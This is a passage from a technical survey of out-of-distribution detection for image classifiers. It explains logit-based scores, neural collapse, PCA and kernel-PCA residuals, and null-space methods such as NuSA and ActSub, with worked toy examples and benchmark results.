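*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* provides some independent support from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The activation direction that raises all logits equally nearly coincides with the right singular vector of W that has the smallest nonzero singular value, as a small r would imply. However, ID activations vary a good deal along that direction, so the sum of the logits is only roughly constant.

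Step 5 holds for every input, so ID and OOD logits lie near the same subspace, which has one dimension missing. The rank of the ID logits and the dimension available to all inputs both fall from C to C − 1, so the rank condition still fails and the missing dimension does not help a spectral detector. A detector that measured the small remaining movement in the missing direction would be measuring the activations along r, which is a leftover from the random initial weights.

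### What a fixed sum means for the scores

If the logits have a fixed sum, the full vector of softmax probabilities determines them. Papers often say that the softmax discards the size of the logits, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding a nonzero constant would change the sum. When the logits sum to zero, the energy score equals the average of −log pₖ over all classes. For the teapot, the average of the three values, 0.02, 4.02 and 5.02, is 3.02, as in the table. MSP is less informative in such a network because it keeps only the largest probability.

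Liu and colleagues interpret low energy as high probability density of the input. Cross-entropy alone can't justify this, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its loss. A fixed sum rules out this shift, so energy scores can be compared between images, but they still aren't densities.

Liang and colleagues' detector, LogitGap, is the maximum logit minus the average of the others. They motivate it with measurements on CLIP, where ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits, but ID images have a higher maximum and lower values elsewhere. If the logits had exactly the same sum for every input, LogitGap over all classes would rank inputs just as the maximum logit does, because a higher maximum would mean a lower average for the others. In practice, they keep only the highest logits, by default those of the top fifth of the classes. For CIFAR-10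 this leaves two, so the score is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. This difference contains information that the maximum logit alone does not, and it seems to be useful. On their CIFAR-10 network, LogitGap had an average FPR95 of 34.9%, against 48.2% for the maximum logit and 37.2% for MSP.

### From 512 activations to ten logits

The head, one step earlier, loses more information. W has one row per class, so its rank is at most C. A network with 512 penultimate activations and ten classes therefore has at least 502 independent directions in which the activations can move without changing any logit. If r is close to zero, one of the remaining ten has almost no effect either.

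*ViM* (2022) calls this "the missing info in logits" and adds that the projection also corrupts the PCA residual. An activation vector that leaves the ID subspace only along directions that W maps to zero, like image A's in the toy network, still produces ordinary logits.

The number of lost directions depends on the shape of the head. A ResNet-18 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K has 512 activations, so W can have rank 512 and lose nothing. The logits of both ID and OOD inputs then lie in the same 512-dimensional subspace of the 1,000-dimensional logit space, so the subspace itself does not separate them.

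The number of directions also doesn't show how much useful information they carry. *WeiPer* (2024) applied PCA to the penultimate activations of a CIFAR-10 network and compared ID images with CIFAR-100 images. The two differed most along the first ten principal components, one per class, and less along the next ten. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD, and which directions are most useful seems to depend on how far the OOD data is from the ID data. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* applied the same similarity score to different parts of the activation vector. On near-OOD data, the directions that most affect the logits gave a slightly higher AUROC (70% against 68%). On far-OOD data, the directions with little or no effect on the logits were much better (93% against 76%). A detector restricted to logits therefore probably loses the most performance on inputs that look nothing like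 the training data, which people tend to assume are easy to detect.

### Blends of known classes

Logit scores detect inputs that lie between classes, such as image B of the toy network, which subspace tests on logits and activations accept. Suppose typical images of two classes have the logits (8, −4, −4) and (−4, 8, −4). An input halfway between them has (2, 2, −4). Its maximum logit is 2, compared with 8 for either class, and its energy score is 2.7. Both scores are convex functions of the logits, so a weighted average of two inputs' logits never scores above the same weighted average of their scores.

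Some training methods make OOD inputs resemble such blends. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also trains a bird classifier on outlier images, and one added loss term makes OOD logits shrink towards zero and gather around the centre of the ID data. The paper plots this with PCA, but a PCA residual would be a poor detector because points at the centre of the data have almost no residual. The length of the logit vector separates OOD from ID inputs better.

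A blend need not be OOD. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and a good classifier should be unsure which label to pick. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested how well logit scores separate these multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of unseen classes, and found an AUROC of only about 60%. Logit scores can also miss inputs that are OOD. The networks were as confident on striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on ID images, and the scores did little better than chance. Across 14 ImageNet networks, four logit scores had an average FPR95 above 60%. The paper concludes that these scores measure uncertainty about the label, not the chance that an input is OOD. I expect better formulas to help with cases like the husky, but not with the striped textures.

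### Detectors that fit the shape of the logits

A few detectors do model where ID logits lie. OpenMax (2016) measures distances from each class's centre, and a later method trains the network to gather each class around a fixed anchor point. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists both among logit-based detectors, but neither uses a principal subspace.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) comes closer. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the logits of each class and scores a new input by its cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance to the most likely one. The method uses a covariance matrix but discards no directions. If the sum of the logits is nearly constant, the Mahalanobis distance has the drawback of giving the leftover direction r as much weight as a contrast between two classes.

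No detector that runs PCA on logits has seriously competed with the confidence scores. Seleznova and colleagues made the same observation about the leading logit detectors, and it still holds after LogitGap, Shijo and colleagues' method and *TriScore*.

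## PCA and kernel PCA on the last hidden layer

Penultimate activations still contain the information that the head discards, and in a well-trained classifier they are close to low rank, as a subspace test requires. The low rank is largely a result of neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020).

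### Neural collapse and the number of dimensions

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of network on seven image datasets and kept going long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the network can become more confident in answers that are already right. As it fell, four things happened:

1. The activations of each class gathered ever more tightly around their class mean.
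2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The row of W for each class turned to point in the direction of that class's mean.
4. The head's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle around the overall mean, 120 degrees apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1), so the means of ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.

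The number of dimensions follows from the first property. The covariance of the activations is the sum of a within-class part and a between-class part. As the within-class part shrinks towards zero, only the spread of the C class means around their average remains. If the classes are equally common, the centred means sum to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. A detector that doesn't subtract the overall mean may need one more, hence the rule of thumb of one dimension per class. In a ResNet-18 with 512 activations and ten classes, complete collapse would leave 503 directions with no variance.

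The second property does not change this count, but it spreads the variance equally over the C − 1 directions, so the number of directions needed to keep 90% of the variance is a check on how complete the collapse is. If it is complete, that number should be about 900 of the 999 directions for ImageNet-1K, and all nine for CIFAR-10. *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses subspaces that keep about 90%. This took nine dimensions for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, as predicted, but only 256 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet class means are evidently far from equally spaced, probably because similar classes such as dog breeds lie close together.

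Exact collapse is an idealisation that real networks approach without reaching, as *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) explains. The paper also notes that most mathematical models of collapse treat the activations as free variables, unconnected to the images. The tendency towards collapse appears early in training, though, so a detector can benefit from it even in a network not trained to the limit.

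### Choosing the layer

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured collapse layer by layer in three networks on five datasets. Within-class spread fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept improving up to the last layer. On easy datasets such as MNIST, classifying by the nearest class mean in a fairly early layer gave the same result as the whole network. On CIFAR-100 this happened only in the final layers, and within-class spread showed no significant decrease over training.

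Since low rank depends on within-class spread, a middle layer could already suit a subspace test when the ID classes are easy to tell apart. An earlier layer may also retain properties, such as image style, that later layers suppress. But Parker and colleagues measured only training images, so their results don't show how any layer represents OOD images. They also trained with a squared-error loss, partly because it produces stronger collapse than cross-entropy.

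Direct evidence from detection favours the last hidden layer, although it comes from a distance method. *ViM* tested the Mahalanobis detector on BiT, a large residual network trained on ImageNet-1K. The detector's average AUROC was 87% with activations from the last hidden layer alone, but 56% when lower layers were added. Scoring inputs by their largest softmax probability gave 77%. The last hidden layer is therefore a sensible default, and an earlier layer is worth trying mainly when the ID task is easy.

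### Why the plain residual fails

The simplest detector fits PCA to the ID activations and scores each input by its residual, without using the logits. It often works badly. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, Fang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 57%. The AUROC was 88% on textures but about 45% on two collections of scene photographs, where the OOD images tended to have smaller residuals than the ID images.

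Guan and colleagues traced the failure to the length of the activation vectors. The residual depends on both a vector's length and its angle to the principal subspace. OOD images have larger angles on average, as the method assumes, but they also have shorter vectors, and the two effects offset each other. For example, an ID vector with length 20 and an angle of 30 degrees would have a residual of 10.0, while an OOD vector with length 14 and an angle of 45 degrees would have a residual of 9.9.

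The difference in length is large enough to matter on real data. Guan and colleagues estimated the average squared distance from the ID mean, allowing for the skewed distribution of the activations. Their lowest estimate for ImageNet-1K was 393, while their highest estimate for each of four OOD datasets was between 334 and 388. They did not establish the cause of the difference.

Their remedy is to divide the residual by the length of the activation vector:

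r(x) = ‖(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)‖ / ‖z‖.

This helps, but r alone still separates ID from OOD weakly, so they multiply it into a logit score. With the energy score, the result is

D(x) = (1 − r(x)) · log ∑ⱼ exp(lⱼ),

where a low value means an unusual input. An image with an energy score of 12 keeps 8.4 of it if r is 0.3, but only 6 if r is 0.5.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the multiplication cut the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 49.5%. Most of the gain came from textures, where FPR95 fell from 54% to 29%, while on the Places scene photographs it fell by less than a point. The largest improvement came with ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large activations before computing the energy score. Its FPR95 fell from 31.4% to 18.7%. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was less clear. With a ResNet-34, the multiplication raised the energy score's AUROC by one point but also raised its FPR95 by half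 a point.

### ViM: the residual as an extra logit

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds the residual to the energy score instead of multiplying. It works in four steps.

1. Move the origin of the activation space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. When W has full row rank, the logits then equal W(z − o), with no separate constants. A network with fewer activations than classes generally allows only an approximate cancellation.
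2. Find the principal subspace of the shifted ID activations and compute the residual length e(x) of the new input.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant α, the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual. This puts the residual on the same scale as a typical winning logit.
4. Treat αe(x) as the logit of an additional class, "OOD", and apply the softmax to all C + 1 logits. The probability of the extra class is the score.

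If v = αe(x), that probability is exp(v) / (exp(v) + ∑ⱼ exp(lⱼ)). It ranks inputs in exactly the same order as

αe(x) − log ∑ⱼ exp(lⱼ),

the scaled residual minus the energy score. Suppose training images have an average maximum logit of 10 and an average residual of 5, so α is 2. An image with a residual of 4 and an energy score of 11 gets 8 − 11 = −3, or an OOD probability of 5%. One with a residual of 8 and an energy score of 9 gets 16 − 9 = 7, or 99.9%.

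The two terms complement each other because the residual doesn't take into account which class an image resembles, and the energy score misses whatever the head discards. On BiT, *ViM* reports an average AUROC of 84.1% for the residual, 78.5% for energy and 90.9% for the combination. The combination did best on textures, at 98.9%. It came third on iNaturalist's plants and animals, where the residuals were smallest, averaging 4.7 compared with 8.2 for textures.

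These gains depend on the network. On a ResNet-50d, a modified ResNet-50, *ViM* reports average AUROCs of 89% for the ViM method and 71% for energy. Guan and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 and partly different OOD data, and found that both methods scored 86%. On MobileNet, a smaller network, ViM was nearly eight points worse than energy. ViM doesn't divide the residual by the vector's length, so the cancellation between angle and length could affect it too, though neither team tested that explanation.

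*ViM* uses a subspace of 1,000 dimensions for networks with more than 1,500 activations and 512 for the rest. On a network with exactly 512 activations, keeping 512 dimensions would leave no residual. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet test data, avoids this by keeping half the dimensions in networks with fewer than 768 activations. In *ViM*'s tests, the exact number of dimensions made little difference within a sensible range.

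### NECO and NCI: two uses of neural collapse

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, base their detector on a fifth property, which concerns OOD data. As training continues, they observe, the mean activation vector of an OOD dataset becomes nearly perpendicular to the ID class means. They tracked this with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the OOD data, in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. If OOD vectors are perpendicular to the class means, their projections onto the ID subspace are short, so NECO scores an input by its projection ratio:

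NECO(x) = ‖UUᵀz‖ / ‖z‖.

The basic score doesn't use the logits, though an optional version multiplies it by the largest one.

NECO and the normalised error r measure almost the same thing. If both used the same origin throughout, NECO² + r² would equal 1 by Pythagoras' theorem, and the two scores would rank every input identically. The formulas differ only because r subtracts the ID mean before projecting and then divides by the length of the uncentred vector. So when published results for the two detectors differ, the cause is more likely to be the centring, the number of dimensions or the accompanying logit score than the underlying idea.

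The perpendicular means are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the ID subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, and two OOD images have the vectors (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1). Their mean, (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to the plane, yet each image has a projection ratio of 0.95. This cancellation requires negative activations, which a vision transformer can produce. A standard ResNet's penultimate activations are never negative, so if the OOD mean were exactly perpendicular to the class means, every OOD image would be too. In practice the angle is only approximately 90 degrees, so individual images can still be far from perpendicular.

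Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the third property instead. If class means line up with the rows of W, the centred activations of an ID image should point along w_c, the row for the predicted class c. Their detector, NCI, scores

(z − μ) · w_c / ‖z − μ‖ + α‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations and α is a small weight. A low score means an unusual input. They choose α with images of random noise, so they need no real OOD data.

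NCI's first term uses the value of the winning logit as well as the predicted class. The product (z − μ) · w_c is the winning logit minus its average over the training images, because the constant b cancels. The first term is therefore a centred maximum logit divided by the length of the centred activation vector. Liu and Qin add the second term to restore some of the length information that the division removes, because ID vectors tend to be longer. Guan and colleagues left open why they are longer. Liu and Qin suggest that training pushes ID activations outwards to separate the classes, but does not push OOD activations in this way.

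NCI can detect blends of known classes because it doesn't test for a subspace. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, an input whose features lie halfway between two class means is inside the ID subspace, so its residual is zero. But its angle to either class's row of W is 48 degrees, compared with almost zero for an ordinary image.

The tendency that NCI relies on appears well before full neural collapse. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs, NCI detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for the largest softmax probability. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, where ID images cluster less tightly, Liu and Qin rely more on the length term.

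### Kernel PCA

Fang and colleagues attribute the failure of plain PCA to the curved shape of the data. A flat subspace fits a curved region badly because it also has to include the space the region curves around. Kernel PCA maps the activations to a space where the region is flatter before applying PCA. Fang and colleagues propose two versions, CoP and CoRP, neither of which uses the logits.

CoP (cosine mapping followed by PCA) divides each activation vector by its length and then runs ordinary PCA, including the usual subtraction of the mean. This removes the difference in length that Guan and colleagues identified. It can also detect some inputs whose residual was zero before rescaling, which dividing the finished residual by length cannot do. In the toy network with three activations, the ID vectors were (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and image B, at (1.1, 0.9, 0), lay on the line between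 them, so its residual was zero. After rescaling, the ID vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and B is (0.77, 0.63, 0). All three now lie on a circle, and B is 0.29 away from the straight line between the two ID vectors, so CoP can detect it.

CoRP (cosine and random Fourier feature mappings followed by PCA) adds a Gaussian kernel, which gives two rescaled vectors a and b the similarity exp(−γ‖a − b‖²). The number γ sets the width, and a larger γ makes similarity fall off faster with distance. Kernel PCA normally needs a table of similarities between all pairs of training images, which for ImageNet-1K has about 1.6 trillion entries. CoRP approximates the kernel with random waves instead:

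1. Rescale the activation vector z to length one.
2. Draw M random vectors ωᵢ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2γ in each direction, and M random phases uᵢ between 0 and 2π. Keep them fixed for all images.
3. Compute the M new features √(2/M) · cos(ωᵢ · z + uᵢ).
4. Run PCA on these features and use the residual as the score.

The inner product of two images' new features is approximately their Gaussian similarity. Averaging over the random phases leaves the mean of cos(ω · (a − b)), which for these normally distributed ω is exactly exp(−γ‖a − b‖²).

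### A curved region becomes separable

Suppose one activation responds to fur, a second to wheels and a third to grass. The ID photographs show animals or cars, with varying amounts of grass, but never fur and wheels together. After rescaling to unit length, the vectors trace two arcs, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) and from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). An OOD image of a furry car gives (0.71, 0.71, 0).

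If the five training vectors are the three end points and the middle of each arc, they vary in three directions, and a rule that keeps 99% of the variance keeps all three directions. The residual is then zero for every possible image, including the furry car.

We can now add a fourth coordinate, the product of the fur and wheel activations. It is zero for every ID image, so the ID data do not vary in that direction, but it is 0.5 for the furry car. PCA on the four coordinates gives the car a residual of 0.5.

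A Gaussian kernel includes such products automatically, because its expansion contains products of every degree in the activations. With γ = 1, the exact kernel and the same five training vectors, the furry car has a residual of 0.67. A new ID image a quarter of the way along the fur-to-grass arc has a residual of 0.20, which is above zero because five examples describe the arcs only roughly.

### Which kernels work, and how wide

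Fang and colleagues compared eight feature maps on the ImageNet ResNet-50, averaging over iNaturalist, two scene datasets and textures.

| Map applied before PCA | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain PCA) | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| Polynomial | 96.9% | 47.2% |
| Laplacian | 94.8% | 50.2% |
| Gaussian | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| Unit length (CoP) | 58.4% | 83.9% |
| Unit length, then polynomial | 68.0% | 78.0% |
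| Unit length, then Laplacian | 62.5% | 80.6% |
| Unit length, then Gaussian (CoRP) | 48.6% | 87.5% |

Rescaling to unit length accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the Gaussian kernel does no better than chance. A likely reason is that raw activation vectors are so far apart that their similarities are nearly zero, which leaves no structure for PCA to find. After rescaling, the Gaussian kernel adds nearly four points of AUROC, while the other two kernels make the results worse.

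The Laplacian result is a reason not to choose a kernel by theory alone. The Laplacian kernel resembles the Abel kernel, which can separate any closed set, but it uses the sum of absolute differences instead of the Euclidean distance. The Gaussian kernel has no such guarantee, yet it worked better here. The guarantee assumes an exact kernel and an amount of data that grows without limit, whereas Fang and colleagues approximated the kernel with a finite number of random features.

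The width also matters. Two perpendicular unit vectors have a similarity of 0.37 when γ is 0.5 but only 0.00005 when γ is 5. If γ is very large, every image is nearly perpendicular to every other, and PCA becomes meaningless. If γ is very small, the method approaches PCA on the rescaled vectors, which is CoP. Fang and colleagues found that moderate values within the range 0.5 to 5 worked best, and they say γ needs careful tuning for each ID dataset. This tuning is a practical drawback, because one can't tell from ID data alone which width detects the most OOD images. More random features also help, and they used 4,096 for the ResNet-50.

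On ImageNet-1K, CoRP stores 29 megabytes and takes 0.09 milliseconds per image, while nearest-neighbour detection stores about 20 gigabytes of training activations and takes 15.6 milliseconds. CoRP also improves logit detectors more than the normalised error r does. Multiplying the energy score by CoRP's score instead of r lowered the average FPR95 from 49.5% to 32.7%, though with ReAct the difference was only one point.

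Later results suggest that much of this success depends on the rescaling, not the kernel. Mahalanobis++ (2025) rescales the activations to unit length before applying the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. In tests by Shen and colleagues, its FPR95 on ImageNet-1K was 49.5%, almost the same as CoRP's 48.6%. On CIFAR-10 it did much better, with 19.6% compared with CoRP's 31.8%.

### Training the activations for a subspace test

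All the detectors so far use the network without changing it. Outlier exposure instead fine-tunes the network with auxiliary images from outside the ID classes, usually training it to make uncertain predictions on them. RecOE, by Shen and colleagues, applies this idea to the activations. It learns one subspace for ID images and another for the auxiliary outliers while adjusting the network to keep the two apart.

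Each activation vector is first rescaled to length one. For each subspace, RecOE subtracts that subspace's own mean and computes the squared residual, E_in for the ID subspace and E_aux for the outlier subspace. Training adds three terms to the usual classification loss:

- A fitting term lowers E_in for ID images and E_aux for outliers.
- A separation term penalises an image whose residual in the opposite subspace is below a margin m.
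- A smaller term penalises directions that the two subspaces share.

The score is E_aux − E_in, which doesn't use the logits, and a low value means an unusual input. The subspaces start at half their final size and grow during training, so that the main directions settle first. Their final size is 64 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet-1K.

On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, RecOE reached an average FPR95 of 4.4%, compared with 13.8% for standard outlier exposure. Removing the separation term raised RecOE's average FPR95 to 29.2%, and removing the fitting term raised it to 14.9%, but the penalty on shared directions had little effect.

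On ImageNet-1K, with outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, the average FPR95 was 36.3%. Using only the ID subspace raised it to 38.2%, so most of the benefit seems to come from shaping the activations around a single subspace. Learning the two subspaces without changing the network gave 46.8%, only slightly better than CoRP, but took about a tenth of the training time.

The margin is 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an image that exceeds it incurs no further penalty. For ImageNet-1K the margin is 5, which no image can reach because the squared distance between a unit vector and a mean of unit vectors is at most 4. The separation term therefore penalizes every ImageNet-1K image throughout training.

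The average also obscures large differences between datasets. RecOE's FPR95 on iNaturalist was 8%, compared with 50% for CoRP, but on textures it was 55%, compared with 9%. ImageNet-21K contains many plants and animals, so the outliers probably looked much more like iNaturalist images than like close-up textures. Shen and colleagues also tried a harder setting, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. There, RecOE's FPR95 was 63.6%, better than the 69.2% of standard outlier exposure, but its AUROC was five points lower. RecOE is a good choice when the auxiliary images resemble the OOD inputs that the classifier will meet, but users usually can't be sure of that in advance.

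### Nothing forces OOD activations out of the subspace

Neural collapse explains why ID activations occupy few dimensions, but it describes only training images. Ordinary training uses no OOD images, and the loss has no term that rewards the network for mapping them elsewhere. *In or Out?* says ViM relies on the idea that OOD activations should also extend outside the principal subspace, and the other residual detectors make the same assumption.

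The residual can miss an okapi, which has striped legs like a zebra and a body rather like a horse's. A classifier that knows zebras and horses but not okapis may respond with the features it uses for those two classes, in a new proportion. The activations then lie between the two class means, inside the principal subspace, so the residual is small. NCI and CoP may still detect the okapi because they also react to blends. But if the network represents the okapi as an ordinary horse, no detector that uses only penultimate activations can tell the two apart.

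This would fit the experiments, where residuals are large for textures and much smaller for photographs of animals, plants and scenes. Outlier exposure pushes some OOD activations out of the subspace, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for kinds of OOD data absent from training. Taking the subspace from W instead of the data changes which departures a detector counts, but the detector still can't find a departure that isn't in the activations.

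## Null-space methods and ActSub: activation directions the classifier ignores

PCA splits activation space by how much the ID data vary in each direction. The head's weights can also split it into directions that change the logits and directions that don't. An input can be unusual along the directions that don't change the logits without affecting a logit score, so several detectors use those directions.

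### Null-space analysis

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, start from the null space of W, the activation directions that W maps to zero. They show an image that looks badly corrupted to a person, but the network can't distinguish it from the original because the added noise lies in a null space.

Their score, NuSA, is the share of the activation vector's length that lies in the directions the head uses:

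NuSA(x) = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖, with P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.

The matrix P projects onto the row space of W, which is everything perpendicular to its null space. A low score means an unusual input. (The formula for P assumes that the rows of W are linearly independent, but a row space exists in any case.)

In the toy network with three activations, the head uses only the difference between the first two. Both kinds of ID image score 0.71, image A scores 0.50 and image B scores 0.10. B's score is low because its first two activations are nearly equal and almost cancel in the logits. NuSA detects both OOD images, including the blend B, which a subspace test on the raw activations accepts. The ID images score below 1 because the row space of W doesn't have to contain the ID data. So a score below 1 doesn't prove that an input is OOD, and the threshold has to be set using ID images.

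The null space contains only the zero vector when the rank of W equals the number of activations. This requires at least as many classes as activations, and is normally the case for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 activations. Every input then has a NuSA score of 1, so the method cannot detect out-of-distribution inputs.

The original evidence for NuSA is thin. Cook and colleagues took features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, trained a small classifier on some of the ten classes and used the rest as outliers. With five known classes, NuSA did better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than three others, including nearest neighbours. The feature network had already been trained on all ten classes, so the "unknown" classes were not new to it. There is also a problem with the training loss, which includes λ times the NuSA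 score. The sign of this term is probably wrong, because minimising the loss as printed would lower the scores of training images, and low scores are supposed to indicate outliers.

*ViM* tests NuSA on a larger scale, using the BiT network trained on ImageNet-1K. NuSA detected textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 86.9% for the best softmax-based score and 97.7% for the PCA residual.

### Low variance and low influence

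The PCA residual and the null space coincide in a fully collapsed network. The rows of W line up with the centred class means, so the directions the head uses are exactly those along which ID activations vary. Yang and colleagues express this as a bound on how large the head's output can be for a vector outside the class subspace, and expect this bound to be small under neural collapse.

Some overlap also arises for a more general reason. The loss gradient with respect to W is (p − y)zᵀ, so each training image changes the rows of W only along its own activation vector. If training activations have no component in some direction, only weight decay affects W in that direction, and it shrinks the weights towards zero. The head therefore gradually becomes less sensitive to directions absent from the training activations, provided that those activations have largely stopped changing.

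A classifier head can ignore lighting even if lighting causes large variations in the activations. It can also rely on a direction with little variance, such as the one that separates huskies from malamutes.

Suppose a network has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and its logits are (z₁, −z₁), so the head ignores z₂. If the ID images give activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0), PCA with one direction keeps the first axis and discards the second, which is the null space of W. If lighting changes z₂ so that the ID images give (2, 6), (2, −6), (−2, 6) and (−2, −6), the variance is 4 along the first axis and 36 along the second. PCA then keeps the second axis, and its residual is |z₁|, the size of the only activation the head uses.

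| Image | PCA residual | NuSA score |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four ID images | 2 | 0.32 |
| (7, 6) | 7 | 0.76 |
| (2, 15) | 2 | 0.13 |

PCA flags the image at (7, 6), which NuSA scores as more ordinary than the ID images, while NuSA flags the image at (2, 15), which has an ordinary PCA residual.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, shows a similar separation in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The softmax-invariant direction, which raises all logits equally, overlaps with many high-variance PCA directions, most of all the highest-variance one. A PCA detector puts most of this direction in the principal subspace, which the residual excludes.

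### ActSub's two components

ActSub, the detector that Zöngür and his co-authors propose, extends the null space to include directions that affect the logits only slightly. It uses the singular value decomposition

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. A step of length one along the i-th direction moves the logit vector by a distance equal to the i-th singular value, which is the i-th diagonal entry of Σ. The first k directions form the decisive subspace, and the rest form the insignificant subspace, which includes the whole null space. Projecting the activation vector onto each subspace gives its decisive and insignificant components.

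ActSub sets k so that the two components have about the same average length on training images. At this k, the decisive component alone gives nearly the full classification accuracy, even though it keeps only about half of the squared length. Raising or lowering k made detection worse.

Two propositions motivate the method. They are hypotheses backed by experiments, and the paper doesn't prove them.

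Proposition 3.1 states that directions with little effect on the output can help separate ID from OOD activations. Training pushes activations towards the directions of the known classes, and OOD activations also end up along those directions, which makes them harder to distinguish from ID activations. The loss doesn't push activations along directions that the head ignores, so the team expects the network to behave there much as it did before training, when its weights were random. Earlier work found that random networks produce useful features for classification.

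The comparison with a random network is loose because both components come from the same earlier layers, and training those layers for the decisive component can also alter the insignificant one. Yang and colleagues also found that training can suppress such directions. When they fine-tuned a DINOv2 model on images from a single domain, the effective rank of its activations fell during training, and FPR95 tended to rise.

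Activation-shaping detectors, such as ReAct and SCALE, modify the activations before computing the energy score. SCALE, for example, multiplies the activation vector by a factor that depends on its largest entries. Proposition 3.2 states that insignificant directions can interfere with this step. In the toy network with three activations, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 5) both give the logits (2, −2). A crude shaping rule that keeps only the largest activation turns them into (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5), which give the logits (3, −3) and (0, 0). Removing the part the classifier ignores before shaping leaves (1, −1, 0) in both cases, so any shaping rule then gives the same result for both.

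### Combining similarity and energy

To score the insignificant component of a new image, ActSub searches a random tenth of the training images for those whose insignificant components are closest to it in direction. The score is −log(1 − c), where c is the average cosine similarity between the new image's component and theirs. The logarithm spreads out similarities near 1, so 0.90 and 0.99 become 2.3 and 4.6.

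For the decisive component, ActSub applies a shaping method, usually SCALE, and computes the energy score from the resulting logits. The final score is

(similarity score)^λ × (energy score),

where a low value means an unusual input. With λ = 2, an image with an energy score of 12 and an average similarity of 0.9 scores 64. If the similarity drops to 0.7, the score falls to 17.

The exponent λ is 2 for ResNet-50, 1 for ViT-B/16 and 0.5 for MobileNetV2. The team tuned it on OOD images, using NINCO for the main ImageNet experiments and handwritten digits for CIFAR. ActSub therefore needs some OOD data in practice, unlike a detector whose settings come only from ID images.

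### Results on near-OOD and far-OOD data

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the two scores failed on different datasets. The table gives FPR95, with SCALE and the best version of the kernel PCA detector CoRP for comparison.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, insignificant component | 42.8% | 56.7% | 69.2% | 8.5% | 44.3% |
| Energy with SCALE, decisive component | 6.7% | 15.2% | 22.0% | 43.5% | 21.8% |
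| ActSub (both) | 7.2% | 16.7% | 25.6% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| SCALE on the whole vector | 9.5% | 23.3% | 34.5% | 12.9% | 20.1% |
| CoRP with activation shaping | 10.8% | 18.7% | 28.7% | 12.6% | 17.7% |

The energy score on the decisive component does very well on photographs of plants, animals and scenes but poorly on textures, where the similarity score makes up for it. Adding a similarity score to SCALE doesn't have the same effect. SCALE combined with NNGuide, which compares whole activation vectors, averaged 20.6%.

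ActSub's advantage over other detectors was smaller elsewhere. On MobileNetV2, its FPR95 was 21.7%, one point better than the best rival, and the similarity score alone was weak at 68.9%. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 activations, so its null space has only about 280 dimensions, compared with about 1,048 for ResNet-50. That may be part of the reason, though the team did not test it. On a DenseNet-101, ActSub's FPR95 was lower than SCALE's by 2.5 points for CIFAR-10 and 4.6 points for CIFAR-100.

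On the OpenOOD benchmark with ResNet-50, ActSub raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 84.2% and its far-OOD AUROC from 96.5% to 97.0%. SCALE works badly on ViT-B/16, where its near-OOD AUROC was 59.0%. ActSub raised this to 77.1%, or 78.5% with a different confidence score in place of SCALE. The relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, still did better at 80.1%. The ViT has essentially no null space, so ActSub's results on it depend entirely on the relaxed definition of "insignificant".

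### How much the choice of directions matters

The team also ran ActSub with other ways of splitting the activation space. All figures are AUROCs on OpenOOD with ResNet-50, near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

| Source of the split | Similarity score | Energy score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
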